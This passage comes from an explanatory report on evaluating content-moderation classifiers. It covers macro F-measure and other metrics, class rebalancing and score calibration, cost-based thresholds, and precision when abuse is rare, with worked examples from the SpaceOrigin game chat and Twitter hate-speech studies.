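The same happens if the published scores describe only the abusive class. CamemBERT-M would then make 1.47 extra wrong flags for each extra abusive message it finds. At an F-measure of 0.81 for the abusive class, one miss also lowers the score as much as 1.47 wrong flags.

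The classifiers would behave quite differently in use. If the scores are averages, CamemBERT-W flags 7% of the harmless messages and misses 34% of the abusive ones, while CamemBERT-M flags 12% and misses 24%. CamemBERT-W would therefore be better for players who write harmless messages, and CamemBERT-M for those who receive abuse.

Other measures differ on which classifier is better because they weight misses differently relative to wrong flags. The last column of the table gives the number of wrong flags that would lower each score as much as one miss, or a range where that number differs noticeably between the two classifiers.

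| Measure | CamemBERT-W | CamemBERT-M | Price of a miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86.1 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Weighted F-measure | 85.7 | 85.1 | 1.2 |
| Macro F-measure (first formula) | 80.8 | 80.9 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.3–1.6 |
| F-measure, abusive class only | 70.8 | 72.1 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.4 | 82.0 | 2.9 |

CamemBERT-W scores about one point higher on accuracy, while CamemBERT-M scores almost three points higher on balanced accuracy. The rankings differ because missing a case of abuse lowers accuracy only slightly but lowers balanced accuracy a lot. Neither result means that one classifier distinguishes abuse from other content better than the other.

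Classifiers can differ more than CamemBERT-W and CamemBERT-M do and still have the same macro F-measure. In the SpaceOrigin sample, a classifier that wrongly flagged 438 messages, 23% of all harmless ones, and missed no abuse would also have a macro F-measure of 80.9. So would a classifier that flagged nothing wrongly but missed about 308 abusive messages, 47% of the total.

The same thing happened in a SemEval contest to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, whose results Opitz reanalysed. Three of the best eight systems had a macro F-measure of 66.0. One recognised 88% of the tweets in one class and 51% in another, and a second recognised 70% and 64%. The organisers ranked the teams by balanced accuracy, which put the first system in joint first place and the second in fifth, although the second had the highest accuracy of the eight.

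Small differences in score also mean little in a dataset of this size. In any one test in the 2025 study, one more miss would lower the macro F-measure by about 0.2 points. The published gap between the two CamemBERT versions is 0.06 points.

### Whether another measure would do better

The macro F-measure is useful because it drops when a classifier does badly on either class, it doesn't depend on which class is called positive, and a correct decision can only help the score. Opitz suggests that it is popular because it favours classifiers that do well on every class and also label most of the particular dataset correctly. It suits a first comparison of many methods, such as the 24 text and graph methods in the 2025 study, as long as researchers state which formula they used. It is much less useful for choosing between classifiers with similar scores or for predicting how a classifier would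 perform on a platform.

Balanced accuracy is the only standard measure in Opitz's comparison that does not change with class proportions when the classifier's error rates stay the same, so its scores are easier to compare across datasets. But if a dataset has N harmless messages for each abusive one, missing one abusive message lowers balanced accuracy as much as N wrong flags. On the full SpaceOrigin log, N is about 5,170, and few platforms would accept that many wrong flags to catch one ordinary insult.

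Some statisticians prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between the true classes and the classifier's decisions. It is 1 if every decision is correct, 0 if the decisions are no better than chance, and −1 if every decision is wrong:

(correct flags × correctly left alone − wrong flags × misses) / √(flagged × not flagged × abusive × non-abusive)

Supporters of the Matthews correlation coefficient point out that it uses all four outcomes. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) cites the argument that the F-measure is biased because it ignores correct decisions about negative cases, which here are harmless messages left alone. This is a fair criticism of the F-measure for the abusive class, but it doesn't apply to the macro F-measure, which also includes the score for the non-abusive class and so counts those messages.

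The advantage also shrinks as abuse becomes rare. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves that the Matthews correlation converges to that mean as the number of harmless messages the system leaves unflagged grows without limit. On a stream with very little abuse, the Matthews correlation therefore depends almost entirely on precision and recall for the abusive class, as the ordinary F-measure does.

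The coefficient has other drawbacks. It is undefined for a program that never flags anything, as *The Dutch Draw* (2022) notes, because the formula then divides by zero. Its value also changes with the share of abuse, even if the classifier's error rates stay fixed, which *Never mind the metrics* (2022) illustrates by drawing lines of equal score for different class proportions. Nor does it solve the problem of equal scores, since both versions of CamemBERT have a Matthews correlation of 0.62.

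A precision-recall curve gives more information by plotting the precision for the abusive class against its recall at each threshold. A platform that needs a precision of 90% can read off what share of the abuse the classifier would find. Curves for the two CamemBERT versions could also show whether they really differ. If the curves coincided, changing the threshold would turn one version's mix of mistakes into the other's. The 2025 study gives only one pair of precision and recall values for each text method, so readers can't draw the curves.

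Researchers often reduce a curve to the area under it, and this single number again hides some of the detail. *Less Is Moral* (2026) reports the F-measure for hate speech together with the area under a related curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is useful for comparing how well classifiers rank messages before anyone has set a threshold. Because it doesn't depend on a threshold, it can't show what mix of mistakes a classifier makes at a particular one.

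The simplest improvement is to publish precision and recall for each class beside the average. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a paper from a contest on recognising reclaimed slurs, does this for three languages, although the contest ranked systems by macro F-measure. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports precision and recall for harmful content alongside its macro scores. One model, LLaMA-3, had a macro F-measure of 58.4 on a dataset of implicit hate. The researchers concluded that the models they tested tend to flag too much content as harmful. They could not have determined from the macro score alone whether a model flagged too much or too little.

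The main objection to separate scores is that they don't rank the classifiers. One classifier may have better recall for abuse and another better recall for harmless messages, which leaves a contest without a clear winner. Opitz suggests that organisers could name several winners, or average a few measures that they have good reasons to use. If there are only a few classes, Opitz also recommends publishing the recall for each, because recall is more likely than precision to carry over to data with a different share of abuse.

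Cécillon and colleagues could have reported a separate score for each class by adding one column to their tables. With 655 abusive and 1,890 non-abusive messages, readers could then have calculated the number of misses and wrong flags for any method from the two recalls, or from the two class F-measures if the method made at least one mistake. This would have shown them which models made about 60% of their mistakes on harmless messages.

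## How training and thresholds shift errors between the two classes

By the estimated counts, CamemBERT-M flagged 723 messages in a sample that contained 655 abusive ones, so it made more wrong flags than misses. With the same classifier and messages, a slightly higher threshold that removed 70 of those flags would have produced more misses than wrong flags. Changing the mix of classes in the training data has a similar effect, but it shifts the scores instead of the threshold.

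### Correcting the imbalance in training data

A neural network learns in small steps, each meant to reduce its loss, the total penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. Mohammad (2025), in *CoGate-LSTM*, points out that a class's influence on each step shrinks with its share of the data. Only about 0.3% of the Wikipedia comments in that study are threats, so a network can reduce its loss while learning almost nothing about them. In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026), 90.5% of the training texts were not condescending, and a network trained on them learned to label every text as not condescending.

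The simplest correction is undersampling, which means discarding harmless messages at random. For the condescension data, this left just over 1,000 texts out of more than 10,000. The researchers decided this lost too much information, so they created extra condescending examples instead, by deleting random words or replacing words with synonyms. *A comprehensive evaluation of oversampling techniques for enhancing text classification performance* also argues for adding examples, because each discarded text may contain wording that appears nowhere else. It says discarding can make sense when the data are repetitive or computing time is short.

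Oversampling adds abusive messages by copying existing ones or generating new ones. SMOTE, a common method, takes the lists of numbers that represent two similar abusive messages and creates a new list with values between theirs. The new list may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. *An optimized Arabic cyberbullying detection approach based on genetic algorithms* uses SMOTE and acknowledges this risk.

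Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but increases the penalty for mistakes on abusive messages. The usual weight for a class is the total number of messages divided by twice the number in that class. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) used 13,097 toxic and 59,674 non-toxic texts, which gave weights of 2.78 and 0.61, so a mistake on a toxic text counted about 4.6 times as much as one on a non-toxic text. Focal loss instead reduces the penalty for messages that the model already classifies correctly and confidently, so that training concentrates on the difficult ones.

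The best correction for class imbalance is hard to predict. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) compared class weighting with focal loss on three tasks. Weighting did best on two and focal loss on the third, and the degree of imbalance did not reliably indicate which to use.

### Why rebalancing raises every score

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds, the chance that a message is abusive divided by the chance that it is harmless:

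odds of abuse = (abusive messages / harmless messages) × (frequency of this wording in abuse / frequency of this wording in harmless messages)

Discarding harmless messages at random changes the ratio of abusive to harmless messages, but not how common a given wording is within each class. Suppose that 5% of messages are abusive, or one for every 19 harmless ones, and that a certain wording is equally common in both classes. A message with this wording then has a 5% chance of being abusive. If researchers discard 18 of every 19 harmless messages, the two classes become equal in size, and a classifier that learns the correct probabilities from the remaining data will give the same message a score of 50%.

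Every other message's odds also increase by a factor of 19:

| Chance of abuse at 5% prevalence | Score after training on equal classes |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 80% | 99% |

Including each abusive message 19 times, or multiplying the penalty for mistakes on it by 19, has the same effect. Generating new abusive messages does too, if they resemble real abuse. If they don't, they also distort the second factor. In theory the order of the scores stays the same, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will now flag every message that has more than a 5% chance of being abusive.

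A simple formula undoes the shift. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give it for data from which researchers have discarded harmless messages:

*p* = *s* × *k* / (1 − *s* + *s* × *k*)

Here *s* is the classifier's score, *k* is the share of harmless messages that the researchers kept, and *p* is the corrected probability. In the example, *k* is 1/19, so a score of 50% becomes 5% again. After copying or weighting, *k* is one divided by the factor by which the abusive class's weight increased. A score of 50% from a model trained with the Roman Urdu weights would therefore become 18%, the share of toxic texts in that dataset.

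The same reasoning applies when a classifier moves to a stream where abuse is more or less prevalent. *k* is then the ratio of abusive to harmless messages in the new stream divided by the ratio in the training data. If a classifier had learned correct probabilities from the 2025 SpaceOrigin sample, a message in the full log that it scored at 99% would have about a 5% chance of being confirmed abuse.

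Elkan (2001) proves the general result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, assuming that only the share of each class differs between the two datasets. Abusive messages must look the same in both, and so must harmless ones. Randomly discarding messages from one class meets this condition, but moving a classifier from one website to another usually doesn't.

### The Wikipedia experiments

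Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, tested the effects of class balance and subject matter separately. They trained BERT on 15,362 toxic and 144,324 normal comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested it on tweets. The abusive, hateful and normal tweets came from Founta and colleagues' collection, and the sexist and racist ones from Waseem and Hovy's.

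The first experiment trained the classifier on all the toxic comments and varying numbers of randomly selected normal ones. With more normal comments in the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer normal tweets but missed more offensive ones. The macro F-measure hardly changed, from 89.6 with equal classes to 89.9 with the full data, where normal comments outnumbered toxic ones by about nine to one.

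The published results for the full data correspond to about 2,150 wrong flags among 53,851 normal tweets and 7,340 misses among 37,521 offensive tweets. A classifier with 2,000 fewer misses and 2,200 more wrong flags would have almost the same macro F-measure but would flag 8% of normal tweets instead of 4%. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko warn that balancing the classes can cause many mistakes on normal text that an F-measure does not reveal, and they recommend evaluating each class separately.

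The amount of training data mattered much less than the mix of classes. When the researchers expanded a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, average accuracy on each class stayed the same.

An algorithm sorted the comments into 20 topics based on the words they shared. Eleven topics were about running Wikipedia, such as citing sources, deleting articles and blocking vandals. These accounted for 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier trained on comments on these topics alone wrongly flagged many normal tweets, probably because it had learned to treat text as normal when it resembled discussion of editing Wikipedia.

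The table shows the percentage of tweets that the classifier labelled correctly after training on all the comments and after training without some or all of the Wikipedia-specific ones.

| Tweets | All comments | Normal Wikipedia-specific comments removed | All Wikipedia-specific comments removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abusive | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Hateful | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Sexist | 26 | 30 | 28 |
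| Racist | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Normal | 96 | 97 | 97 |

Removing only the normal Wikipedia-specific comments improved the results for every class. The gain on normal tweets was only about one percentage point after rounding, but it matters because the removal also made the training data more balanced, which by itself should have increased the number of wrong flags. Choosing which harmless messages to discard can therefore reduce both kinds of mistake, while discarding them at random mostly reduces one kind and increases the other. The macro F-measure on Wikipedia comments stayed at 89.

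Some mistakes came from differences in definition. The Wikipedia labels cover rude and aggressive comments in general, and the classifier found only about a quarter of the sexist tweets. It also wrongly flagged 74% of the roughly 50 normal tweets that the algorithm assigned to the topic made up mainly of swear words.

### Recent results on rebalancing

Recent studies of rebalancing often report a single score. *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026) found that oversampling raised the F-measure on hateful memes in Nepali from 74 to 76. The improvement could have come from fewer false positives, fewer false negatives or both.

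*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* reports accuracy and macro F-measure before and after rebalancing with both SMOTE and class weights. These two scores and the class sizes are enough to estimate the error rate for each class. The table gives these estimates for sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, assuming that 11% of the test sentences were hateful, as in the whole dataset. Each cell shows the figure before and after rebalancing.

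| Model | Macro F-measure | False positive rate (%) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT | 77.2 → 76.6 | 2.9 → 2.4 | 48 → 52 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 80.2 → 82.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 34 → 34 |
| RoBERTa | 81.1 → 77.6 | 3.0 → 3.6 | 39 → 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.5 → 78.5 | 3.0 → 5.9 | 37 → 33 |
| Gemma-7B | 73.3 → 73.5 | 3.0 → 12.5 | 57 → 23 |

Gemma's macro F-measure barely changed, but its false positive rate quadrupled while its miss rate fell by more than half. In a test set of about 1,090 sentences, that meant roughly 90 more false positives and 40 fewer misses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shifted in the same direction, but by less.

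The other three models did not follow the pattern. The researchers had already used some form of balanced sampling before they added SMOTE and weights, which may be one reason. The test set contained only about 120 hateful sentences, so small differences in the miss rate could be due to chance. Bayes' rule describes what happens to correct probabilities, and the results of a single training run can differ from it.

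A clearer example comes from outside abuse detection. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) trained BERT to recognise sensitive documents, first with equal class weights and then with a weight of 1.6 on the sensitive class. Recall rose from 86.7% to 90.3%, precision fell from 92.2% to 89.0%, and the F-measure stayed between 89 and 90. These figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 8% to 12%. A different system with equal weights had higher precision and recall than the weighted BERT.

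Studies of payment fraud, where the positive class is also rare, show similar results. *Cyber Security Data Science* (2025) found that resampling generally raised recall and lowered precision, although it barely affected several methods based on decision trees. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025), a simple model trained with SMOTE had only 6% precision on data with the original share of fraud.

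### Setting the threshold by cost

If a message has probability *p* of being abusive, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrong flag. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a wrong flag are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, it is 0.2, and if a wrong flag is four times as bad, it is 0.8. As Elkan notes, it can therefore be reasonable to act as if something were true when it is probably false, for example by refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Prevalence does not appear in the rule because *p* already reflects it.

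Elkan also proves that changing the class balance and changing the threshold are interchangeable ways to apply such costs. To get the effect of a threshold of 0.2 from an algorithm that always uses 0.5, researchers can multiply the number of harmless training messages by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. Training on equal classes with a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to using the original data with a threshold equal to the prevalence. At 5% prevalence, this treats one miss as equal to 19 wrong flags. Researchers who balance the classes to help a model learn also adopt these costs, unless they correct the scores or move the threshold afterwards.

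Elkan advises training on the data as given and applying misclassification costs to the resulting probabilities. This separates training from the choice of costs and makes the costs explicit. The argument rests mainly on older methods, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, where Elkan found that rebalancing has little effect on what the algorithm learns. The advice is harder to follow with a network that labels everything harmless when trained on unbalanced data. In that case, researchers can rebalance the training data and correct the scores later.

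Some developers state how they weight each type of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets the threshold for classifiers that detect misuse of Google's Gemini models by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weight is 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless cases that are especially easy to mistake for misuse.

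These weights apply to error rates, not to individual messages. Weighting wrong flags ten times as heavily as misses may therefore protect ordinary users less than it appears to. If only one message in 1,000 were misuse, each miss would change the miss rate about 1,000 times as much as one wrong flag would change the false positive rate. Even with the tenfold weight, one miss would then count as much as about 100 wrong flags.

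### Thresholds that maximise an F-measure

Many researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest F-measure instead of stating costs. For a single class, Lipton and colleagues prove that this threshold is F/2, where F is the highest F-measure the classifier can reach, provided that its scores are correct probabilities. The cost rule gives the same result, because at that threshold a miss weighs 2 − F and a wrong flag weighs F, and F / (F + 2 − F) = F/2.

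The threshold that maximises the F-measure is half the best F-measure the classifier can reach, so it is never above 0.5 and is lower for weaker classifiers. A classifier whose best F-measure is 0.8 should flag messages with at least a 40% chance of being abusive, while one that can reach only 0.2 should flag those with at least a 10% chance. A platform that tunes for the F-measure will therefore flag messages that are less likely to be abusive when its classifier is worse.

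The decision about one message also depends on the others in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% probability gets the label if that is the highest probability in its batch. It doesn't get the label in a large batch where every other item has a 50% probability, because the best threshold there is about one third. In a game chat, a filter could therefore flag a remark on a quiet day but not on a day full of quarrels, even though the harm from a false flag or from missed abuse hasn't changed.

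For the macro F-measure, Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, prove that the best classifier also follows a cost rule. The costs are the amounts by which each kind of mistake changes the score at the optimum. Inserting the price of each error under the first formula gives:

threshold = [F(abusive) × B + (2 − F(non-abusive)) × A] / [2 × (A + B)]

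A is again the number of abusive messages plus the number labeled abusive, and B is the same sum for the non-abusive class. For CamemBERT-M, A is 1,378 and B is 3,712, which makes the threshold 0.41. This value is exact only if the classifier already uses its best threshold; otherwise it is a first approximation. When abuse is rare, B is much larger than A, and the threshold approaches half the F-measure for the abusive class, as in the single-class rule.

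*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) suggests a threshold halfway between the prevalence and 0.5 as a shortcut for the macro F-measure. For the SpaceOrigin sample, this gives 0.38, close to 0.41. But on a stream with hardly any abuse, it gives about 0.25 regardless of the classifier, while the best threshold for a weak classifier may be 0.1 or lower.

Lipton and colleagues describe a system that assigned subject tags to medical articles from a set of 26,853. They set a separate threshold for each tag to maximise the macro F-measure. The system had no useful information about some rare tags. The best threshold for "Platypus" was about 0.0002, and the system assigned that tag to more than a third of the test articles. Averaging the scores over thousands of tags hid the problem. A moderation system with separate categories for rare kinds of abuse could have the same fault.

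### When scores are not probabilities

The cost rule and the F-measure rules assume calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that 30% of messages scored 0.3 are abusive. A support vector machine's raw scores are not probabilities, and rebalancing makes even calibrated scores too high. Suppose researchers trained a model on equal numbers of abusive and harmless messages, then used it on the 2025 SpaceOrigin sample with a threshold of 0.41. It would flag every message with more than a 19% chance of being abusive. A 19% cutoff is right only if a miss is about four times as bad as a wrong flag, whereas the macro F-measure weights a miss 1.4 times as heavily.

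The formula for undoing the shift works only if the model's scores were accurate for the data it was trained on. Otherwise, researchers can use messages with known labels to learn how scores correspond to probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve and was designed for support vector machines. Phelps and colleagues prove that if researchers feed the model's probabilities straight into this curve, it cannot fully correct a model that has learned its undersampled data perfectly. Feeding in the logarithm of the odds instead solves that problem. For models with other errors, they recommend a more flexible curve.

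Researchers can also try many thresholds on labelled messages that the model has not seen and keep the one with the lowest total cost, without relying on the probabilities. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Empirical Thresholding* recommend this because the theoretical threshold is not always the best in practice. In their bank loan example, the costs imply a threshold of 0.75, but the measured optimum was substantially different.

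However, a threshold can score best on labelled messages by chance, especially when the score is the F-measure. Lipton and colleagues simulated an uninformative classifier, for which flagging everything gives the highest expected F-measure. When the positive class was rare, the best-scoring threshold often flagged only a small fraction of the items, even with a million labelled examples. The labelled messages also need to contain abuse in its real proportion. For example, a threshold tuned on the 2025 SpaceOrigin sample would be far too low for the full log.

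## What happens to precision at real prevalence

A classifier can keep the same recall and false positive rate when it moves from a research sample to a platform, but its precision falls if abuse is rarer there. A short derivation gives the size of the fall. In a stream of any length, the correct flags are the abusive messages times the recall, and the wrong flags are the harmless messages times the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

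precision = prevalence × recall / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

In the invented batch of 1,000 messages, this is 0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 64%, the same figure as in the outcome table. The effect of prevalence is easier to see in a ratio:

correct flags / wrong flags = (abusive messages / harmless messages) × (recall / false positive rate)

The first factor depends only on the stream and the second only on the classifier and its threshold. If abuse becomes ten times rarer, the classifier needs a false positive rate about ten times lower to keep the same precision at the same recall. Better recall can't make up the difference, because a classifier that already finds 76% of abuse could increase its correct flags by at most a third. Lowering the false positive rate can improve the ratio of correct to false flags without any such limit.

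### CamemBERT-M on the full SpaceOrigin log

Based on the estimated counts, CamemBERT-M has a recall of about 76% and a false positive rate of about 12% on the 2025 sample. The full log contains 779 confirmed abusive messages and 4,028,564 others. At the same rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 590 messages and wrongly flag about 481,700. Its precision would be 0.12%, or about one correct flag in 800. If the published scores describe only the abusive class, the false positive rate is about 7%, and one flag in 450 would be correct.

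A moderator who read 100 flagged messages an hour would find a confirmed case about once every eight hours, compared with about once every 52 hours when reading messages from the log at random. The classifier would therefore save a lot of work, but too many of its flags would be wrong for it to suspend accounts automatically.

The table holds the error rates fixed as abuse becomes rarer. Its macro F-measures average the two class scores, as in the first formula.

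| Prevalence | Wrong flags per correct flag | Precision | Macro F-measure, CamemBERT-M | Macro F-measure, never flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25.7% (2025 sample) | 0.5 | 68.7% | 80.9 | 42.6 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 41.4% | 72.9 | 47.4 |
| 1% | 16 | 6.0% | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| 0.1% | 157 | 0.6% | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| 0.02% (full log) | 815 | 0.1% | 46.9 | 50.0 |

On a stream like this one, the choice of formula can decide whether CamemBERT-M ranks above a program that never flags anything. On the full log, CamemBERT-M would have an F-measure of 0.2 for the abusive class and 93.6 for the non-abusive class. The average is 46.9, below the program's 50.0. The second formula, which combines average precision with average recall, would give CamemBERT-M 62 on the same counts, 12 points more than the program.

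The false positive rate should be roughly right for the log, because the researchers drew the harmless messages at random. The count of abusive messages is much less reliable, because players don't report all abuse. If only one abusive message in 50 led to a confirmed report, the log would contain about 39,000 abusive messages, and precision would be 5.8%. About one message in seven would have to be abusive for half of the flags to be correct.

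A real operator would also raise the threshold. If the operator was willing to miss half of the confirmed abuse and wanted half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would catch about 390 abusive messages and could make only 390 wrong flags, or one for every 10,300 harmless messages. The SpaceOrigin sample is too small to show whether any threshold achieves this. Even with no wrong flags among its 1,890 harmless messages, the true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be as high as 0.16%, which would mean 6,400 wrong flags on the log. To be reasonably sure that the rate was low enough, the operator would need to test about 31,000 random harmless messages, which the log could easily supply, and find no wrong flags.

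### Scores on balanced and unbalanced data

The SpaceOrigin researchers tested similar methods on two versions of the data, and every score was lower on the version with more harmless messages.

| Method | 2019 (655 abusive, 655 harmless) | 2025 (655 abusive, 1,890 harmless) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hand-chosen text measures | 81.02 | 75.21 |
| Hand-chosen graph measures | 88.90 | 83.40 |
| Best combination of the two | 93.26 | 84.97 |

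The drop may not be due to class imbalance, because the two columns report different measures. Cécillon and colleagues gave the F-measure for the abusive class in 2019, but described their 2025 scores as macro F-measures. The methods changed too. The best combination used late fusion in 2019 and hybrid fusion in 2025. The number of graph measures rose from 459 to 477, and the conversation around each message grew from 1,350 messages in total to as many as 2,000 on either side. The researchers also retrained the classifiers on the new mixture.

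We can use the precision formula to estimate how much of the drop could come from class sizes alone. The best combination in 2019 had a precision of 94.10% and a recall of 92.43%, which means about 38 of the 655 harmless messages, or 5.8%, were wrongly flagged. At that rate, 1,890 harmless messages would produce about 110 wrong flags. Precision would fall to 84.7% and the F-measure for the abusive class to 88.4, but the macro F-measure would be about 92. The extra harmless messages therefore account for about one of the eight lost points if the 2025 score is a macro F-measure, and about five if it is for the abusive class alone. The other changes must explain the rest, but we can't separate their effects using the published results.

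### A random day on Twitter

Few datasets let researchers measure precision at the prevalence found on a platform. One that does is *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a random sample of tweets from all those posted during 24 hours in September 2022. It contains 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful if it attacked someone for belonging to a group, offensive if it contained insults or profanity without such an attack, and neutral otherwise. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

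The researchers tested popular open classifiers, Perspective API and two small language models. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, had a mean across models and samples of 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's constructed cases. On English text, Perspective scored 10.1%, 58.9% and 95.1% respectively. The best classifier did not reach both 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any language or country.

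Tonneau and colleagues conclude that tests on academic datasets greatly overestimate performance in real use, which is the right conclusion for a platform choosing a classifier. But part of the drop from 40% to 9.4% would occur even if the classifiers separated hateful text from other text equally well on every dataset, because average precision depends on prevalence. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the prevalence, so it would score about 0.7% on the random tweets and about 69% on the English HateCheck cases.

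The tweets were also hard to classify. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive. In five of the 12 samples, including the English one, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. Overall, they were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful tweets. At the Portuguese ratio, a classifier flags more offensive tweets than hateful ones unless a hateful tweet is at least 19 times as likely to be flagged as an offensive one.

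Many of these flags would be correct on a platform that also forbids personal attacks. Precision there would be higher than in the HateDay results, partly because the abusive class would be larger.

The researchers found that many neutral tweets with high scores mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, such as one asking who had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that might have been hateful but could not be judged without the rest of the conversation. Ambiguity also contributed to misses, as hateful tweets that had divided the annotators were significantly over-represented among those that the best classifier ranked outside its top 1%. Political hate, which is relatively scarce in academic datasets, was also over-represented among these misses in ten of the 12 samples.

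Because precision was so low, the researchers also considered using the classifiers only to choose tweets for human review. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day for English. At a prevalence of 0.7%, about one in 18 of the tweets they read would be hateful. If they read only the highest-scoring 1%, they would catch between 20% and 40% of hateful tweets in most samples.

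Some of these results are imprecise. The Kenyan sample, for example, contained just 31 hateful tweets. Platforms have private classifiers and information about users that could improve the ranking. The open classifiers were the most downloaded in August 2024, and the language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, had only eight billion parameters each.

### Results with a newer model

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by much of the same team, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The study used 540,000 tweets from the same day. Two thirds were chosen at random, and the rest were sampled to favour tweets with many early likes, replies and shares. Annotators followed Twitter's policy at the time, under which an average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages were hateful. This is lower than HateDay's figure, probably because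 HateDay used a broader definition that included attacks on political groups.

GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. Some of its false positives may come from its instructions, which counted subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate, while Twitter's policy covered direct attacks and incitement to violence. It also gave only a yes or no answer, so the researchers could not raise its threshold. Stronger models have appeared since, and this test does not show how well they would do.

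Perspective was the best conventional classifier in every language. Its average precision ranged from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French, and was 11% in English. The English figure is poor for a system that removes tweets automatically, but it is more than 50 times the score of a random ranking, because only 0.19% of English tweets were hateful. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Roughly one in 22 tweets in that group would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall.

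Such a ranking is more useful if moderators also consider how many people a tweet reaches. Two thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue ordered by both hate score and early engagement, with three people reviewing each tweet. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, while reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets would have cost 16.6%. They assumed that moderators act promptly and recognise every hateful tweet they review.

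Other fields have the same problem with unrealistic test data. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) provides tests for detectors of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate legitimate ones to steal passwords. The tests cover five prevalences, from 0.05% to 5%, so users can see how a detector's results change as phishing becomes rarer. Abuse researchers with a large supply of random harmless messages could build similar tests.

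### How a platform can estimate its own errors

Estimating precision is fairly easy, and the rarity of abuse in the stream does not make it harder. Suppose a platform receives a million messages, 2,900 of them abusive, and its classifier flags 5,000. The platform can draw 1,000 flagged messages at random and have reviewers label them without seeing the classifier's scores. If 400 are abusive, precision is about 40%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

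Misses are much harder to count, because they are scattered among the 995,000 messages that the classifier did not flag. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) describe one way to estimate recall, which is to divide the violations a platform acted on by its estimate of all violations:

recall = (flags × precision) / (messages × prevalence)

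The number of flags must be multiplied by precision, or wrong flags would count as abuse the platform caught. In the example, 40% of the 5,000 flags, or 2,000, are correct, so recall is 2,000 / 2,900, or 69%.

However, the platform does not know the prevalence. If it labels 10,000 random messages, it can expect to find about 29 abusive ones. By chance alone, the true number of abusive messages in the stream could easily be 40% higher or a third lower than this sample suggests. Recall could then be anywhere from about 48% to 100%. To find 100 abusive messages, the platform would have to label about 34,500 messages, or more than half a million on the SpaceOrigin log.

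Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimates of prevalence and recall. If reviewers wrongly judged one harmless message in 1,000 to be abusive, estimated prevalence would rise from 0.29% to 0.39%, and estimated recall would fall from 69% to 51%. Having several people independently review each apparent violation would reduce this problem, but it would not resolve genuine disagreements about whether a message is abusive.

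Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling to reduce the cost of labeling. The platform groups messages by classifier score and labels a larger share of the groups where abuse is more likely. It then multiplies the rate of abuse found in each group by the group's size. In simulations, this method estimated recall efficiently, and the researchers also tried it on part of Reddit.

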